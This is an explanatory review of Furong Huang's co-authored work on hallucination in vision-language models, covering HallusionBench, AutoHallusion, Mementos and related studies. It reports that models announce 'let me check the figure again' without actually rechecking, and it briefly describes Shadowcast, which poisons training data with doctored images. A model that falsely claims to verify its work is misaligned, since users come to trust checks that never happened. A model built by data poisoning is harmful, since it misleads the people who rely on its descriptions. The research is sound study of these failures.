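# Furong Huang's research on hallucination and reliability in vision-language models

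## What is hallucination in a vision-language model, and what has Furong Huang worked on?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds in text. It can caption a photograph, answer questions about it or read figures off a chart. Such models also make false statements about images, often fluently and confidently. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Furong Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has co-written a series of papers on why models hallucinate, how to measure hallucination and how to reduce it through training.

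One of those papers, *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (Agrawal, KV and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple example of hallucination. The image shows an empty kitchen countertop, but the model's description includes a bowl of fruit or a cup of coffee.

### How the picture reaches the language model

These models typically combine an image encoder, a connecting layer and a language model that writes the answer (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The encoder is often adapted from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions.

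Video-LLaVA, the open model that Agrawal and colleagues mainly study, makes the details concrete. Its encoder turns an image into $N_v$ vectors (lists of numbers), each of length $d_v$. The connecting layer is a single matrix $W_p$ that the developers fit during training:

$$V_{\text{proj}} = V W_p$$

Each vector in $V_{\text{proj}}$ has length $d_t$, the same as the language model's word vectors, so the vectors for a piece of the countertop and for the word "countertop" can go in one sequence. In Video-LLaVA, that sequence starts with 35 text tokens (words or parts of words), followed by 256 image vectors and then the remaining text.

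Training happens in two stages. In the first, only the connecting layer changes, while the encoder and the language model stay fixed. In the second, the language model is trained too, on tasks that combine images and text. It starts this stage with tendencies it learned in its original training, which used only text.

In that text, kitchen counters presumably tend to have things on them, because people rarely write about bare ones. The model produces its answer one token at a time, computing the probability of each possible next token from everything earlier in the sequence. After "on the counter there is a", the words alone make "bowl" more likely, and after "a bowl of" they make "fruit" more likely. The vectors from the image should make these words less likely. How much they do so depends on attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier position counts when the model computes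 the next token. Agrawal and colleagues argue that attention favors the text because the language model was originally trained on text. The image vectors are less familiar input, and the second stage of training does not fully correct the imbalance.

This is a hypothesis about one very common design, which places image vectors in the word sequence. Two earlier models, Flamingo and BLIP-2, bring in the image through cross-attention, a more elaborate mechanism. OpenAI has not published the internal layout of GPT-4V, which several of the papers test, so applying the explanation to it takes some guesswork.

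There are also other ways for fruit to end up on the counter. Liu and colleagues list several:

- The encoder may work at low resolution (224 × 224 pixels in the open model LLaVA, 336 × 336 in its successor LLaVA-1.5), and CLIP's training favors prominent objects over backgrounds, counts and spatial relations. A shadow on the worktop could reach the language model as something vaguely bowl-shaped.
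- The connecting layer may be too simple to carry over what the encoder did pick up.
- In some training sets most of the correct answers are "yes", which teaches a model to agree when someone asks whether there is a bowl of fruit.
- Language models wrote much of the instruction data, and their text sometimes mentions objects that the accompanying image does not contain.

A false sentence such as "there is a bowl of fruit on the counter" is not enough to tell whether the model misread the image or barely used it. Much of the work on hallucination therefore goes into designing comparisons that separate these two causes.

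### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, in the sense used here, is a statement in a model's answer that the image does not support. Definitions in the literature differ slightly. Liu and colleagues describe contradictions between the visual input and the text, while Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HallusionBench*, describe information that is not present in the visual content. The two definitions agree on the bowl of fruit, but only the second, broader one covers a sentence such as "the owner has just finished cleaning", which the photograph neither supports nor contradicts.

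Both definitions use the image given to the model as the standard. Many kitchens have a fruit bowl, so the statement may be a reasonable guess about kitchens in general and still be a hallucination about this one.

Such guesses come from the language prior, which is what a model expects to be true from its text training, before it uses the image. The papers also use "textual prior" and "parametric memory" with roughly the same meaning. A language prior is usually useful. For example, some models can answer Guan and colleagues' question "Is New Mexico state larger than Texas state?" without a map. But when the prior conflicts with the image, a model may follow the prior and answer wrongly. An earlier version of the same work, *HallusionBench* by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2023), calls a strong language prior a "double-edged sword" for this reason. The image–text data used later in training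 can teach similar habits, as with the surplus of "yes" answers, so an answer that ignores the picture need not come from the language prior alone.

Object hallucination means naming or describing an object that is not in the image, such as a bowl of fruit. A model can also get an object's properties wrong, by calling a granite counter wooden, or its relation to other objects, by placing the counter on the wrong side of the sink. Given a series of images, it can describe an action that never takes place, such as someone wiping down the counter. This is called behavioral hallucination.

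Object hallucination got most of the early attention, probably in part because it is the easiest kind to count. POPE, a test that Liu and colleagues describe, consists of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a person in the image?". Its designers choose the absent objects at random, by how common they are in the dataset, or by how often they appear with things that are in the picture. The last method might produce a question about a fruit bowl for a picture of a kitchen. Another measure, CHAIR, compares the objects mentioned in a free-form caption with those in a reference caption.

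Free-form answers are harder to score, so researchers often give a second model the question, a reference answer and the first model's answer to grade. Guan and colleagues use the language model GPT-4 to grade answers as "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". GPT-4 doesn't receive the image, so a mistake in the reference answer would carry over into the score.

### Huang's position and public remarks

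Huang is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. According to her department profile, *Furong Huang*, she works on trustworthy machine learning, sequential decision-making and generative AI, with a strong emphasis on models for robotics. Her broader aim, according to the profile, is to build systems that perform well and are also reliable, interpretable and aligned with human values.

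In the University of Maryland interview *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, Huang says she came to the United States from China in 2010 for a PhD. She had a background in electrical engineering and had never heard of machine learning until her advisor suggested a course in it. She says she now focuses on "robust and trustworthy AI agents", both digital and physical, whose actions people can anticipate. She does not discuss hallucination in the interview. Her closest remark is about robots that explore unmapped buildings, where part of the difficulty is getting the robot to interpret what it observes.

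Huang answered a question about hallucination in May 2024, during a public question session on Reddit. The University of Maryland later published an edited version as *Computer Science Assistant Professor Furong Huang Answers Questions About Artificial Intelligence*. The questioner suggested that models are "confidently wrong" because they put fluent grammar ahead of facts. Huang disagreed in part, saying that language models do now understand semantics, but she accepted that the problems exist, "especially with spurious correlations and adversarial examples". A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, and an adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause an error. She said her group had been looking at how to reduce spurious correlation by giving models more context. Later in the session, she called research on hallucination important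 for safe AI.

Her answer was about language models in general and did not mention images, though it is easy to connect spurious correlation to the fruit bowl example. She was an invited speaker at Computer Vision in the Wild (2025), a workshop on AI that combines vision and language. The papers are the source for her views on hallucination in vision-language models specifically.

Those papers are also a fairly small part of her work. Headlines about her from TRAILS, a Maryland-led institute for trustworthy AI, concern watermarks, the security of web agents and safeguards for future systems. TRAILS's profile *Furong Huang* does list one related project on vision-language models, Shadowcast, an attack in which someone plants doctored images in a model's training data so that it later misdescribes what it is shown. An attacker causes those false statements, whereas the models in the hallucination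 papers produce them unprovoked or in response to difficult but honest test questions.

### The papers and her place in them

Huang has co-authored six papers on hallucination. *HallusionBench* is a set of yes-or-no questions, many about images that the researchers altered by hand. *Mementos* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests descriptions of image sequences. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes SIMA, a training method in which a model compares pairs of its own answers. *AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) generates test cases automatically. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to find an error planted in a caption. Agrawal and colleagues mix information from the image into the vectors that represent the text.

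A seventh paper, *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024), often appears alongside these six, but Huang did not co-write it. It presents another method in which a model learns from its own answers.

| Paper | Authors | Date and venue | Huang's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HallusionBench | Guan and colleagues | Preprint October 2023; CVPR, June 2024 | Ninth of twelve authors in the CVPR version |
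| Mementos | Wang and colleagues | Preprint January 2024; ACL 2024 | Last author, joint adviser with Huaxiu Yao |
| SIMA | Wang and colleagues | Preprint May 2024; Findings of NAACL 2025 | Joint adviser with Cao Xiao |
| Calibrated Self-Rewarding | Zhou and colleagues | Preprint May 2024 | Not an author |
| AutoHallusion | Wu and colleagues | Findings of EMNLP 2024 | Ninth of twelve authors |
| ViCrit | Wang and colleagues | Preprint June 2025 | One of three joint advisers |
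| Textual embeddings | Agrawal and colleagues | Preprint November 2025; Findings of ACL 2026 | Last of nine authors |

CVPR is a computer vision conference. ACL, NAACL and EMNLP are language processing conferences, and "Findings" is their companion series for papers accepted outside the main proceedings.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) went through five preprint versions between 23 October 2023 and 25 March 2024. The first lists seven authors, and Huang is not among them. By the last version there were twelve, including Huang. The October abstract already separates the two kinds of error for which the benchmark is best known, answering from the language prior and misreading the image, so that distinction predates her appearance on the paper. Author lists are a crude guide to who did what, and she may have contributed informally before then, but the published record supports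 crediting her only with a share in the expanded benchmark.

Her role is clearer in *Mementos*, SIMA and ViCrit, which each list her as a joint adviser. Xiyao Wang, also at Maryland, is first author of *Mementos* and SIMA and one of three joint first authors of ViCrit. Huang shared these projects with Yao at the University of North Carolina, Xiao at GE Healthcare, and the other two ViCrit advisers, who were at Microsoft. The textual-embedding paper, written with researchers at Dolby Laboratories, does not state each author's role. Last place in a computer science author list usually goes to the senior researcher, which would fit, but this is only a convention.

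The groups behind the benchmarks also overlap. Fuxiao Liu, joint first author of *HallusionBench*, is not listed as an author on the January 2024 preprint of *Mementos* but is on the version published at ACL (2024). Huang later sat on the committee for Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

People probably group Calibrated Self-Rewarding with Huang's work because of shared co-authors. Its link to her is Xiyao Wang, the seventh of its ten authors. Two others, Yiyang Zhou and Huaxiu Yao, also co-authored SIMA, and the two preprints came out in the same month. Calibrated Self-Rewarding is a useful comparison for SIMA, but credit for it belongs to Zhou and colleagues.

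## When a model answers wrongly about a picture, has it misread the picture or ignored it?

A single wrong answer usually can't show whether a model misread the picture or ignored it. HallusionBench, which Huang co-authored, therefore uses control pairs, which ask the same question twice but change, add or remove the image in between. If a model keeps its answer when the new image makes a different one correct, it may be answering from its language prior, an error that Guan and colleagues call language hallucination. If it tries to use the image but misreads it, they call the error a visual illusion, even when the image is a chart or a map.

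### How HallusionBench separates the two

The test has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images. Human editors altered 181 of those images, for example by flipping them, masking parts, recoloring objects or changing the text.

Some questions make no sense without the image, such as whether the orange circle on the right is the same size as the one on the left. For these, the control pair is the original image and an edited version. Other questions are ones a model could answer without an image. The model gets these first with no image, which shows how it answers from prior knowledge, and then with a map, chart or table that may contradict the facts.

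One such question is whether Delaware is the farthest north of four US states: Arizona, Oklahoma, North Carolina and Delaware. In an example from Guan and colleagues' supplement, GPT-4V correctly answers "yes" without a map. When given a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped, it still answers "yes", although the correct answer is now "no". The rules label this failure language hallucination because GPT-4V repeated the real geography despite the map.

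The open model LLaVA-1.5 fails differently on the same pair. It names North Carolina as the farthest north without a map, and Delaware with the edited map. Both answers are wrong and they disagree, so the label is "mixed", meaning that both the model's knowledge and its reading of the map were faulty.

One example of a misreading involves a medal table from the 2008 Olympics. China won 51 gold medals, which GPT-4V states correctly when it has no table. The editors changed China's total to 23, putting it second. Given this edited table, GPT-4V reports that China has 36, which is the United States' total. The model evidently took a figure from the table but attached it to the wrong country, and the error is labeled visual illusion. GPT-4V still concluded that China came first, so memory may have contributed to the mistake.

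The rules need only the grades for the two answers, whether the answers agree, and whether the image is an edited one:

| First answer | Second answer | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original image: wrong or unclear | Any | Visual illusion |
| Original image: correct | Edited image: wrong, same answer | Language hallucination |
| Original image: correct | Edited image: unclear, or wrong in a different way | Visual illusion |
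| No image: correct | Edited image: wrong, same answer | Language hallucination |
| No image: correct | Any other wrong or unclear answer | Visual illusion |
| No image: unclear | Wrong or unclear | Visual illusion |
| No image: wrong | Correct, or wrong with the same answer | Language hallucination |
| No image: wrong | Wrong with a different answer | Mixed |

The questions are yes-or-no, but an answer can still be "wrong in a different way" because the grader also considers the explanation. In one pair, GPT-4V correctly says that two lines are not equal but says the vertical one is longer when it is shorter.

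### How well did the models do?

The main measure is question-pair accuracy. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for every version of the image, including the no-image version that some questions have. A model that always answers "yes" can get half of the individual answers right but gets no credit for any question whose correct answer changes between versions. Random guessing gets a yes-or-no question with two versions fully right 25% of the time, and one with three versions 12.5% of the time. HallusionBench averages about two and a half versions per question, and random answers scored 15.60%.

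GPT-4V got 31.42% of the questions right when people graded its answers and 28.79% when GPT-4 did, about twice the random score. By the human grading, 67.58% of its individual answers were right.

The abstract puts every other model below 16%, but Claude 3 scores 21.76% in the results table. The abstract mentions Claude 3, so the 16% figure may be left over from an earlier version. Guan and colleagues also write that two open models, BLIP2-T5 (15.16%) and mPLUG-Owl-v2 (13.85%), beat random answers on this measure, but only GPT-4V and Claude 3 did.

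Edited images were the hardest. With GPT-4 as grader, GPT-4V's accuracy was 75.60% on the questions classed as easy and 37.67% on those with edited images, where random answers scored 39.06%. This baseline is odd, because random answers to yes-or-no questions should be right about half the time, and bad luck can't plausibly explain an 11-point shortfall over hundreds of questions. The paper gives no explanation. GPT-4V scored about 1 point below the reported baseline, but it would be about 12 points below a baseline of 50%.

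Some models also had a strong bias toward "yes". LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" about 27 percentage points more often than was correct, and roughly three-quarters of its wrong answers were "yes". GPT-4V's excess was only about 6 points. Guan and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because training data contains more "yes" answers than "no" answers.

A bias toward answering "yes" can affect the diagnosis as well as the score. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for the original image and "no" for the edited one. A model that always answers "yes" gets the first right and gives the same answer for the second. The rules label this language hallucination, even though the model may not have used any prior knowledge about the subject.

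A similar problem arises with image sequences. GPT-4V correctly answered that Homer Simpson disappears into the bushes in a series of frames, but gave the same answer when the frames ran backwards and he came out. It made the same kind of mistake with a car parking and a plug going into a socket. Guan and colleagues conclude that the model can't tell a sequence from its reverse. That is a failure to read the images, but their rules classify it as language hallucination because the model answered correctly at first and then gave the same answer when the input was altered.

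### Is the language prior really the main problem?

The paper's introduction emphasizes the language prior, arguing that it often overshadows what is in the image. In the human grading, however, 21.86% of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucination, 46.17% visual illusion and 31.97% mixed. Even if every mixed case were language hallucination, language hallucination would account for only slightly over half of the failures. Visual illusion was the largest category for all 15 models except BLIP2-T5.

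The conflict is partly a matter of wording. Guan and colleagues conclude that models usually fall back on prior knowledge *when they have it*, but the percentages also include questions where the model had none. Testing the conclusion would require separate percentages for the questions where the model had prior knowledge of the answer, and the paper doesn't report them.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look. They are inferred from patterns in the answers, without measuring what happens inside the model, and several rules assign visual illusion by default. If a question needs an image, any failure on the original image gets that label, whatever the cause. An unclear answer to an edited image after a correct first answer gets it too. In one example, the editors lengthened a vertical line, and GPT-4V declined to say whether it was longer than the horizontal one, explaining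 that such pictures often demonstrate a well-known illusion in which the lines are equal. The rules label this visual illusion, although the model's stated reason came from memory. Guan and colleagues note in the caption that the rules can detect only visual illusion in this case, and that reading the response gives more information.

A model that seems to have ignored a picture may instead have misread it. GPT-4V would have given the same two answers whether it ignored the swapped map or couldn't read the state labels and used its memory because it had nothing else.

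The drop in accuracy on edited images is better evidence for the language prior, since a model whose only problem was poor perception should also do badly on the originals. However, the edits might be harder to see than the details needed to answer the original questions, and HallusionBench has no comparison that would rule this out.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) took 27 classic optical illusions and made versions in which the usual answer is false, for example by making two famously equal lines unequal. They also made matched controls with the same change but without the surrounding pattern that creates the illusion. If a model can detect the difference in the control but not in the illusion, poor perception is not the whole explanation. To get credit, a model had to answer correctly both when asked whether the two things were the same and when asked whether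 they were different, so guessing would score about 25%.

GPT-5's score fell from 91.72% on the original illusions to 4.45% on the altered ones, and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls. The change was hard to detect even without the illusion, but the familiar pattern roughly doubled the drop, which fits an answer from memory. By contrast, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 74.48% to 10.72% on the controls and did poorly on the illusions throughout, which suggests that it could not detect the change. Claude Opus 4.1 was in between, with drops of about 40 points on both.

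Sun and colleagues conclude that models keep their answers for more than one reason, and they challenge the view that the language prior is the only one. Their results also suggest that the mix of causes varies by model, so HallusionBench's figures for GPT-4V wouldn't transfer to newer models even if the labels were perfect.

They also told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered images by 63.97 points but cut its accuracy on the originals by 84.30 points. If the model had only started comparing the shapes accurately, its accuracy on the originals should not have fallen. Perhaps it became susceptible to the illusion, as people are, or perhaps the instruction just made it more likely to answer "different".

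### HallusionBench scores in 2026

The newest models in HallusionBench's own results table date from early 2024. Developers still use the test, and their scores for later models are much higher than 31.42%. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, an announcement from February 2026, has this comparison:

| Model | HallusionBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 71.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.6 |
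| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.1 |

Smaller models are not far behind. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B lists 70.0 for that model and 63.2 for GPT-5 mini.

How much progress this represents depends on the metric, which Alibaba Cloud does not state. EvalScope's *hallusion bench*, the documentation for a current testing tool, lists three: accuracy per answer, accuracy per image (every question about an image must be right) and question-pair accuracy. With GPT-4 as grader, GPT-4V scored 65.28%, 39.88% and 28.79% on these, for an average of 44.65%. The best model in the table, at 71.4, is only about 6 points ahead of GPT-4V if its score is accuracy per answer, but has more than double GPT-4V's score if it is question-pair accuracy.

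The set of questions also seems to have changed. Stanford's AIMS database lists 951 items for HallusionBench, which equals the original's 447 questions with an unedited image plus its 504 with an edited one. The 178 questions without an image have apparently been dropped. EvalScope also uses the questions with images by default. Without the other questions, there is no record of how a model answers without the map, so the rules for the Delaware example can't be applied. A score on the shorter version measures accuracy on difficult images but can't show how often a model's prior overrode them.

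The answer key appears to contain some errors. One question without an image is whether China is the third-largest country by land area, and the key's answer is "yes". GPT-4V answered "no", explaining that China is second by land area and third by total area. In their caption, Guan and colleagues call this the correct and most rigorous answer, which contradicts their own key. Another answer in the key is that China is the world's most populous country, although India overtook it in 2023 by United Nations estimates. The shorter version seems to omit both questions, and two examples are weak evidence of the error rate in the rest.

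Higher scores could also come from training on the test. The questions and answers are public, and many of the original images came from the internet, so either could have entered a model's training data. Alibaba Cloud's announcement does not mention any check for this. A fresh set of edited images would be a better test, and AutoHallusion can generate such cases automatically.

### Do models look again when they say they will?

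Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and often include remarks such as "let me check the figure again". If they really did check, they could catch their own misreadings. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method called VisualSwap to test whether models really do check.

The researchers built 800 pairs of similar images from existing tests, mostly of mathematics. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a detail such as an angle of 50° instead of 60° changes the answer. The model first reasons about one image. The researchers then add a sentence to its reasoning stating that it will check the figure again, swap in the other image, and let the model continue. The model processes the new image from scratch, so it has full access to it, but its earlier reasoning still describes the old one. To succeed, it must detect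 the mismatch and answer for the new image.

The 15 models, all open-weight, mostly failed. ERNIE-4.5-VL-Thinking did worst, getting 19.6% right after the swap, compared with 76.0% when shown the new images alone.

In a second version of the experiment, the user told the model to check the image again after its reasoning had ended. Shi and colleagues report this for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "Thinking" models are trained to write long reasoning, while "Instruct" models are the ordinary versions.

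| Model | New image alone | After the swap | After the user's request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The last row gives about as clear an answer to this section's question as any of these studies. The large Thinking model's errors came more from failing to use the new image than from misreading it. It read the image when a user asked it to, even with all of its old reasoning still in its context. When its own output included a statement that it would check, it mostly continued as before.

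Shi and colleagues report somewhat larger drops than the table implies, such as 54.6 points instead of 50.3 for this model. They define the baseline as accuracy on the new image, but the numbers they use match accuracy on the old one. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Their claim that Thinking models are nearly three times as vulnerable is about right for the larger Qwen3-VL models, but the ratio is under two for the 8B model and ERNIE.

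The cause seems to be the model's own earlier text. The large Thinking model had its normal accuracy when the researchers removed all of its old reasoning, and its accuracy fell as they kept more of it. They also found that attention to the image rose after the model's own announcement, but rose roughly twice as much after a user's request. When they doubled the attention weight on the image, the 8B Thinking model's score rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the attention and the answers improved. HallusionBench's labels don't provide this kind of evidence about a model's workings.

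Here the model relies on something it wrote a moment earlier about a particular angle instead of on the image. This is a little different from a language prior, which would come from what the model learned about angles in general during text training. HallusionBench has no category for this kind of error, because the models it tested mostly gave short answers.

The swap is also artificial, since images don't normally change halfway through an answer, and it is somewhat reasonable for a model to rely on its earlier description. Five volunteers found the relevant difference in every pair they received, but they were comparing two images, while the model had one image and a text that didn't match it. The more relevant case in ordinary use is a model that misreads the image at the start and then writes that it is checking the image. VisualSwap suggests that the check would often miss the error,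 but it doesn't measure how often.

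## What leads models to describe objects and actions that are not there?

Many of HallusionBench's edits contradict facts, such as the position of Delaware on a map. Other errors may come from looser expectations about everyday scenes, such as that an office usually has a keyboard or that someone holding a racket is probably playing tennis. Huang co-authored two benchmarks on errors of this kind. AutoHallusion mostly concerns objects in single images, and Mementos covers both objects and actions in image sequences.

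### How AutoHallusion builds an image to fool a model

Editing images by hand is slow, and hand-picked cases may not be typical. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoHallusion*, automated the work. Their program starts with a scene, which is either a generated image or a photograph from COCO, a standard dataset. An object detector lists what the scene contains. The program then uses text alone to probe which objects the model under test expects to find together, and makes one of three edits:

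- It inserts an object that clashes with the scene, such as a cooking pot in an office, and asks about the pot.
- It inserts one of a usual pair, such as a coffee maker, and asks about the other, such as coffee beans.
- It erases an object that the rest of the scene strongly implies and asks whether that object is there.

The last two edits can produce object hallucination. With the cooking pot, the model is expected to make the opposite error and overlook something that is in the image.

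Wu and colleagues state the goal as an optimization problem. Let $I$ be the image, $q$ the question, $y$ the true answer and $C$ a text description of other things in the scene. With $d$ as a measure of how far apart two answers are in meaning, the aim is to choose these so as to

$$\max \; d[f_{\text{image}}(I,q),\,y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d[f_{\text{image}}(I,q),\,f_{\text{text}}(C,q)] \le \epsilon$$

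Here $f_{\text{image}}$ is the model's answer with the image and $f_{\text{text}}$ is its answer from the description alone. In the ideal case, $f_{\text{image}}$ is far from the truth but close to $f_{\text{text}}$. This is hard to optimize directly, so the three edits serve as shortcuts.

The program detects errors by having GPT-4V grade each answer against the known contents of the edited image and by looking for contradictions between answers. In one example, GPT-4V first answers that no smartphone is visible. When the question mentions that there is a person in the image, it answers that the person seems to be holding one while running. One of these answers must be false, even if the edit went wrong and the answer key is unreliable. Neither check tests the condition in the formula, so an error counts whether or not it matches the model's text-only answer.

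### What the 97.7% and 98.7% success rates measure

Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 97.7% on generated images and 98.7% on photographs across five models and three kinds of edit. A case appears to count as a success if the model gives a wrong or contradictory answer to any question in that case.

That makes high rates fairly easy to reach. If a model got a third of questions wrong, independently of one another, ten questions about an image would produce at least one error 98% of the time. The program also chooses the object and edits the image to suit the model it is testing. The rates therefore measure how reliably a search finds a failure, not how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. On a fixed set of questions that Wu and colleagues selected from these cases, GPT-4V answered 66.0% correctly and Claude 3 answered 37.1%. These questions are still harder than those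 in ordinary use because they came from a search for failures.

A more informative experiment varied how well the inserted object fits the scene, with GPT-4V as the model:

| Inserted object | Cases with any error | Cases with a wrong answer about whether the object is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen to clash with the scene | 96.0% | 62.0% |
| Chosen at random | 98.5% | 50.5% |
| Chosen to fit the scene | 93.0% | 27.5% |

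The overall success rate barely depends on whether the object is surprising, but the figures in the last column do, and they are much better evidence that expectations matter. Visibility matters too, since the same kind of wrong answer fell from 78.5% to 43.5% of cases when the clashing object grew from 100 to 400 pixels across in an image 1,024 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of visibility to the image encoder.

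Models also tend to do better on images built around another model's expectations. Gemini Pro Vision answered wrongly about an object's presence in 99.5% of cases with pairs it had suggested itself, compared with 67.0% with GPT-4V's pairs. LLaVA-1.5's error rate fell similarly, though Claude 3 did slightly worse on GPT-4V's pairs. If poor visual perception were the whole problem, it shouldn't matter much whose expectations the images were built to exploit.

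### Mementos and descriptions of actions

Wang and colleagues built Mementos to study behavioral hallucination. It has 4,761 image sequences: 3,505 from videos of daily life, 1,101 from recordings of robots and 155 from wordless comics. From each daily-life video, they kept the first frame and then one frame in every hundred, so a model often has to infer an action from stills taken before and after it. The model has to write a paragraph about what is happening.

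GPT-4 then extracts the objects and actions from the model's paragraph and from a reference description that people wrote or corrected. The score depends on how many match. For example, the reference might describe a child opening a door, picking up a box, carrying it and putting it down, while the model's paragraph includes the first two actions but adds waving, running and laughing.

- Recall is the share of the reference's actions that the model mentions: 2 of 4, or 50%.
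- Precision is the share of the model's actions that are in the reference: 2 of 5, or 40%.
- F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, which gives 44%.

F1 combines recall, which falls when a model leaves things out, with precision, which falls when it invents them. In the daily-life category, GPT-4V's F1 was 53.51% for objects and 33.59% for behaviors. Most of the nine models scored lower on behaviors than on objects.

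GPT-4V's behavior scores on the robot sequences were 60.72% for recall and 24.43% for precision. It mentioned most of the reference actions, but about three-quarters of the actions it mentioned had no match. Those unmatched actions were not necessarily hallucinations, because the references cover only the main actions, and for robots there are often just two, such as picking something up and placing it. A model could correctly write that the arm approaches, lowers, grips, lifts, moves and releases, and still get low precision. Gemini had lower recall (46.43%) and higher precision (38.13%), which may just mean that it wrote less.

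Another weakness of the matching is its lists of synonyms, which Wang and colleagues compiled from descriptions by GPT-4V, LLaVA and Gemini, three of the model families they were testing. If another model uses a synonym that isn't on the list, the action is counted as both missing and invented. GPT-4V had an additional advantage on the daily-life videos because it drafted the reference descriptions, using existing questions and answers about the videos. People then corrected the drafts. I expect the scoring to miss more synonyms for actions than for objects, since there are more ways to phrase "picks up" than "box", so some of the gap between objects and behaviors may come from the scoring.

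Wang and colleagues checked the extraction step by having people extract the keywords for 200 sequences and four models. The scores mostly changed by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the models stayed in about the same order. This suggests that GPT-4 extracts keywords well, but it gives little evidence about whether the synonym lists are fair. Mementos is probably more useful for its examples of errors, and for comparing versions of one model (as in the later work on SIMA), than for ranking different models.

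### Does a wrong object lead to a wrong action?

Wang and colleagues propose three causes, the first being that object errors lead to action errors. In one example, a model mistakes the setting for a tennis court, then describes someone holding a racket and playing tennis.

Across sequences, the correlation between object scores and behavior scores is mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues call this weak but present, which seems fair. For GPT-4V on daily-life sequences, the correlation between F1 scores is 0.132, so differences in object scores account for less than 2% of the variation in behavior scores. On robot sequences it is 0.011, which they attribute to the robot arm performing most of the actions and GPT-4V usually identifying the arm correctly.

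A correlation also can't show which error came first. Dark or cluttered images would lower both scores without either error causing the other. The tennis example is persuasive as a single case, but judging by the numbers, most action errors seem to have some other source.

### Actions that usually go together

The second proposed cause is co-occurrence, meaning that models report actions that usually accompany what they see. For example, a robot arm opens a drawer by gripping its side, but the model writes that the arm grabs the handle and pulls. Mementos supports this explanation only with individual cases.

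Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *MoHallBench*. They calculated how often each action occurs with each object in a set of household videos, then asked models about actions that were likely but absent. They asked each question in two forms, whether the video shows the action and whether it shows no one doing it, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 50%.

The open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57.3% for the least expected actions and 22.9% for the most expected. The second score is so far below 50% that a habit of answering "yes" can't explain it, so the model must often have affirmed the absent action in both forms of the question.

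Surprisingly, among the likely actions, Qwen3-VL-8B did best on those tied to a particular object (67.3%) and much worse on those that go with almost anything, such as picking something up (30.3%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs stronger visual confirmation before it reports a distinctive action. Alternatively, some of the generic actions may have occurred but annotators didn't label them. Either way, the drawer handle may be a less typical example than it looks, because gripping a handle is fairly specific to drawers and doors.

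### Do early errors compound?

The third proposed cause is a "snowball effect", in which an early mistake leads to more mistakes later. One robot sequence fits this explanation. The arm seems to be heading for a cube in the first image but lowers toward a disc in the second. The model identifies the cube as the target and bases the rest of its description on that.

The general evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues show that recall falls for GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 as daily-life episodes include more events. But they describe precision as the measure of hallucination, and recall could fall simply because the models left more out. In one of their examples, the model makes an early error, then stops describing and never mentions a child pushing a box back along the hallway. They count this omission as another result of snowballing. They may be right, but a model that writes one paragraph about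 any episode would also have lower recall on long ones, even without an early error.

*NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts invented and omitted events separately, using videos with a clip from another video spliced in. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented 9.7% of the events it described and omitted 15.3% of the original video's events. GPT-4o invented 13.6% and omitted 26.3%. Because the models omitted so many events, recall is a poor substitute for a direct count of hallucinations.

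Zheng, Qian and colleagues offer a rival explanation for why errors appear late in a description in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025). They studied three open models' descriptions of single images and confirmed that invented objects tend to come late. When they cropped each image to about a third of its area, which left less to describe, the invented objects came earlier. The same happened when they supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details.

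They suggest that when a model runs out of things it can recognize, it fills in what would plausibly be there to keep the description complete and coherent without repeating itself, so length itself isn't the cause. The cropping experiment is stronger evidence for this than the one that supplies two sentences. Supplying them arguably puts the model further into a long description from the start, so length could also explain that result.

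Two other findings fit the idea of filling in. When Zheng and colleagues had models describe the same images using five different prompts, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one response. Random drift would produce less repetition. They also asked models to imagine what might be outside the frame, and the answers helped predict which objects the models would invent, though this worked poorly for MiniGPT-4.

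Zheng and colleagues studied objects, not actions, so their results don't refute snowballing in image sequences. They do suggest a different prediction, that models should invent the most when there is little to describe. GPT-4V's low precision on short robot episodes would fit this prediction, although the brief references could also explain it. To test snowballing directly, researchers could correct a model's first mistake and see whether the later ones disappear.

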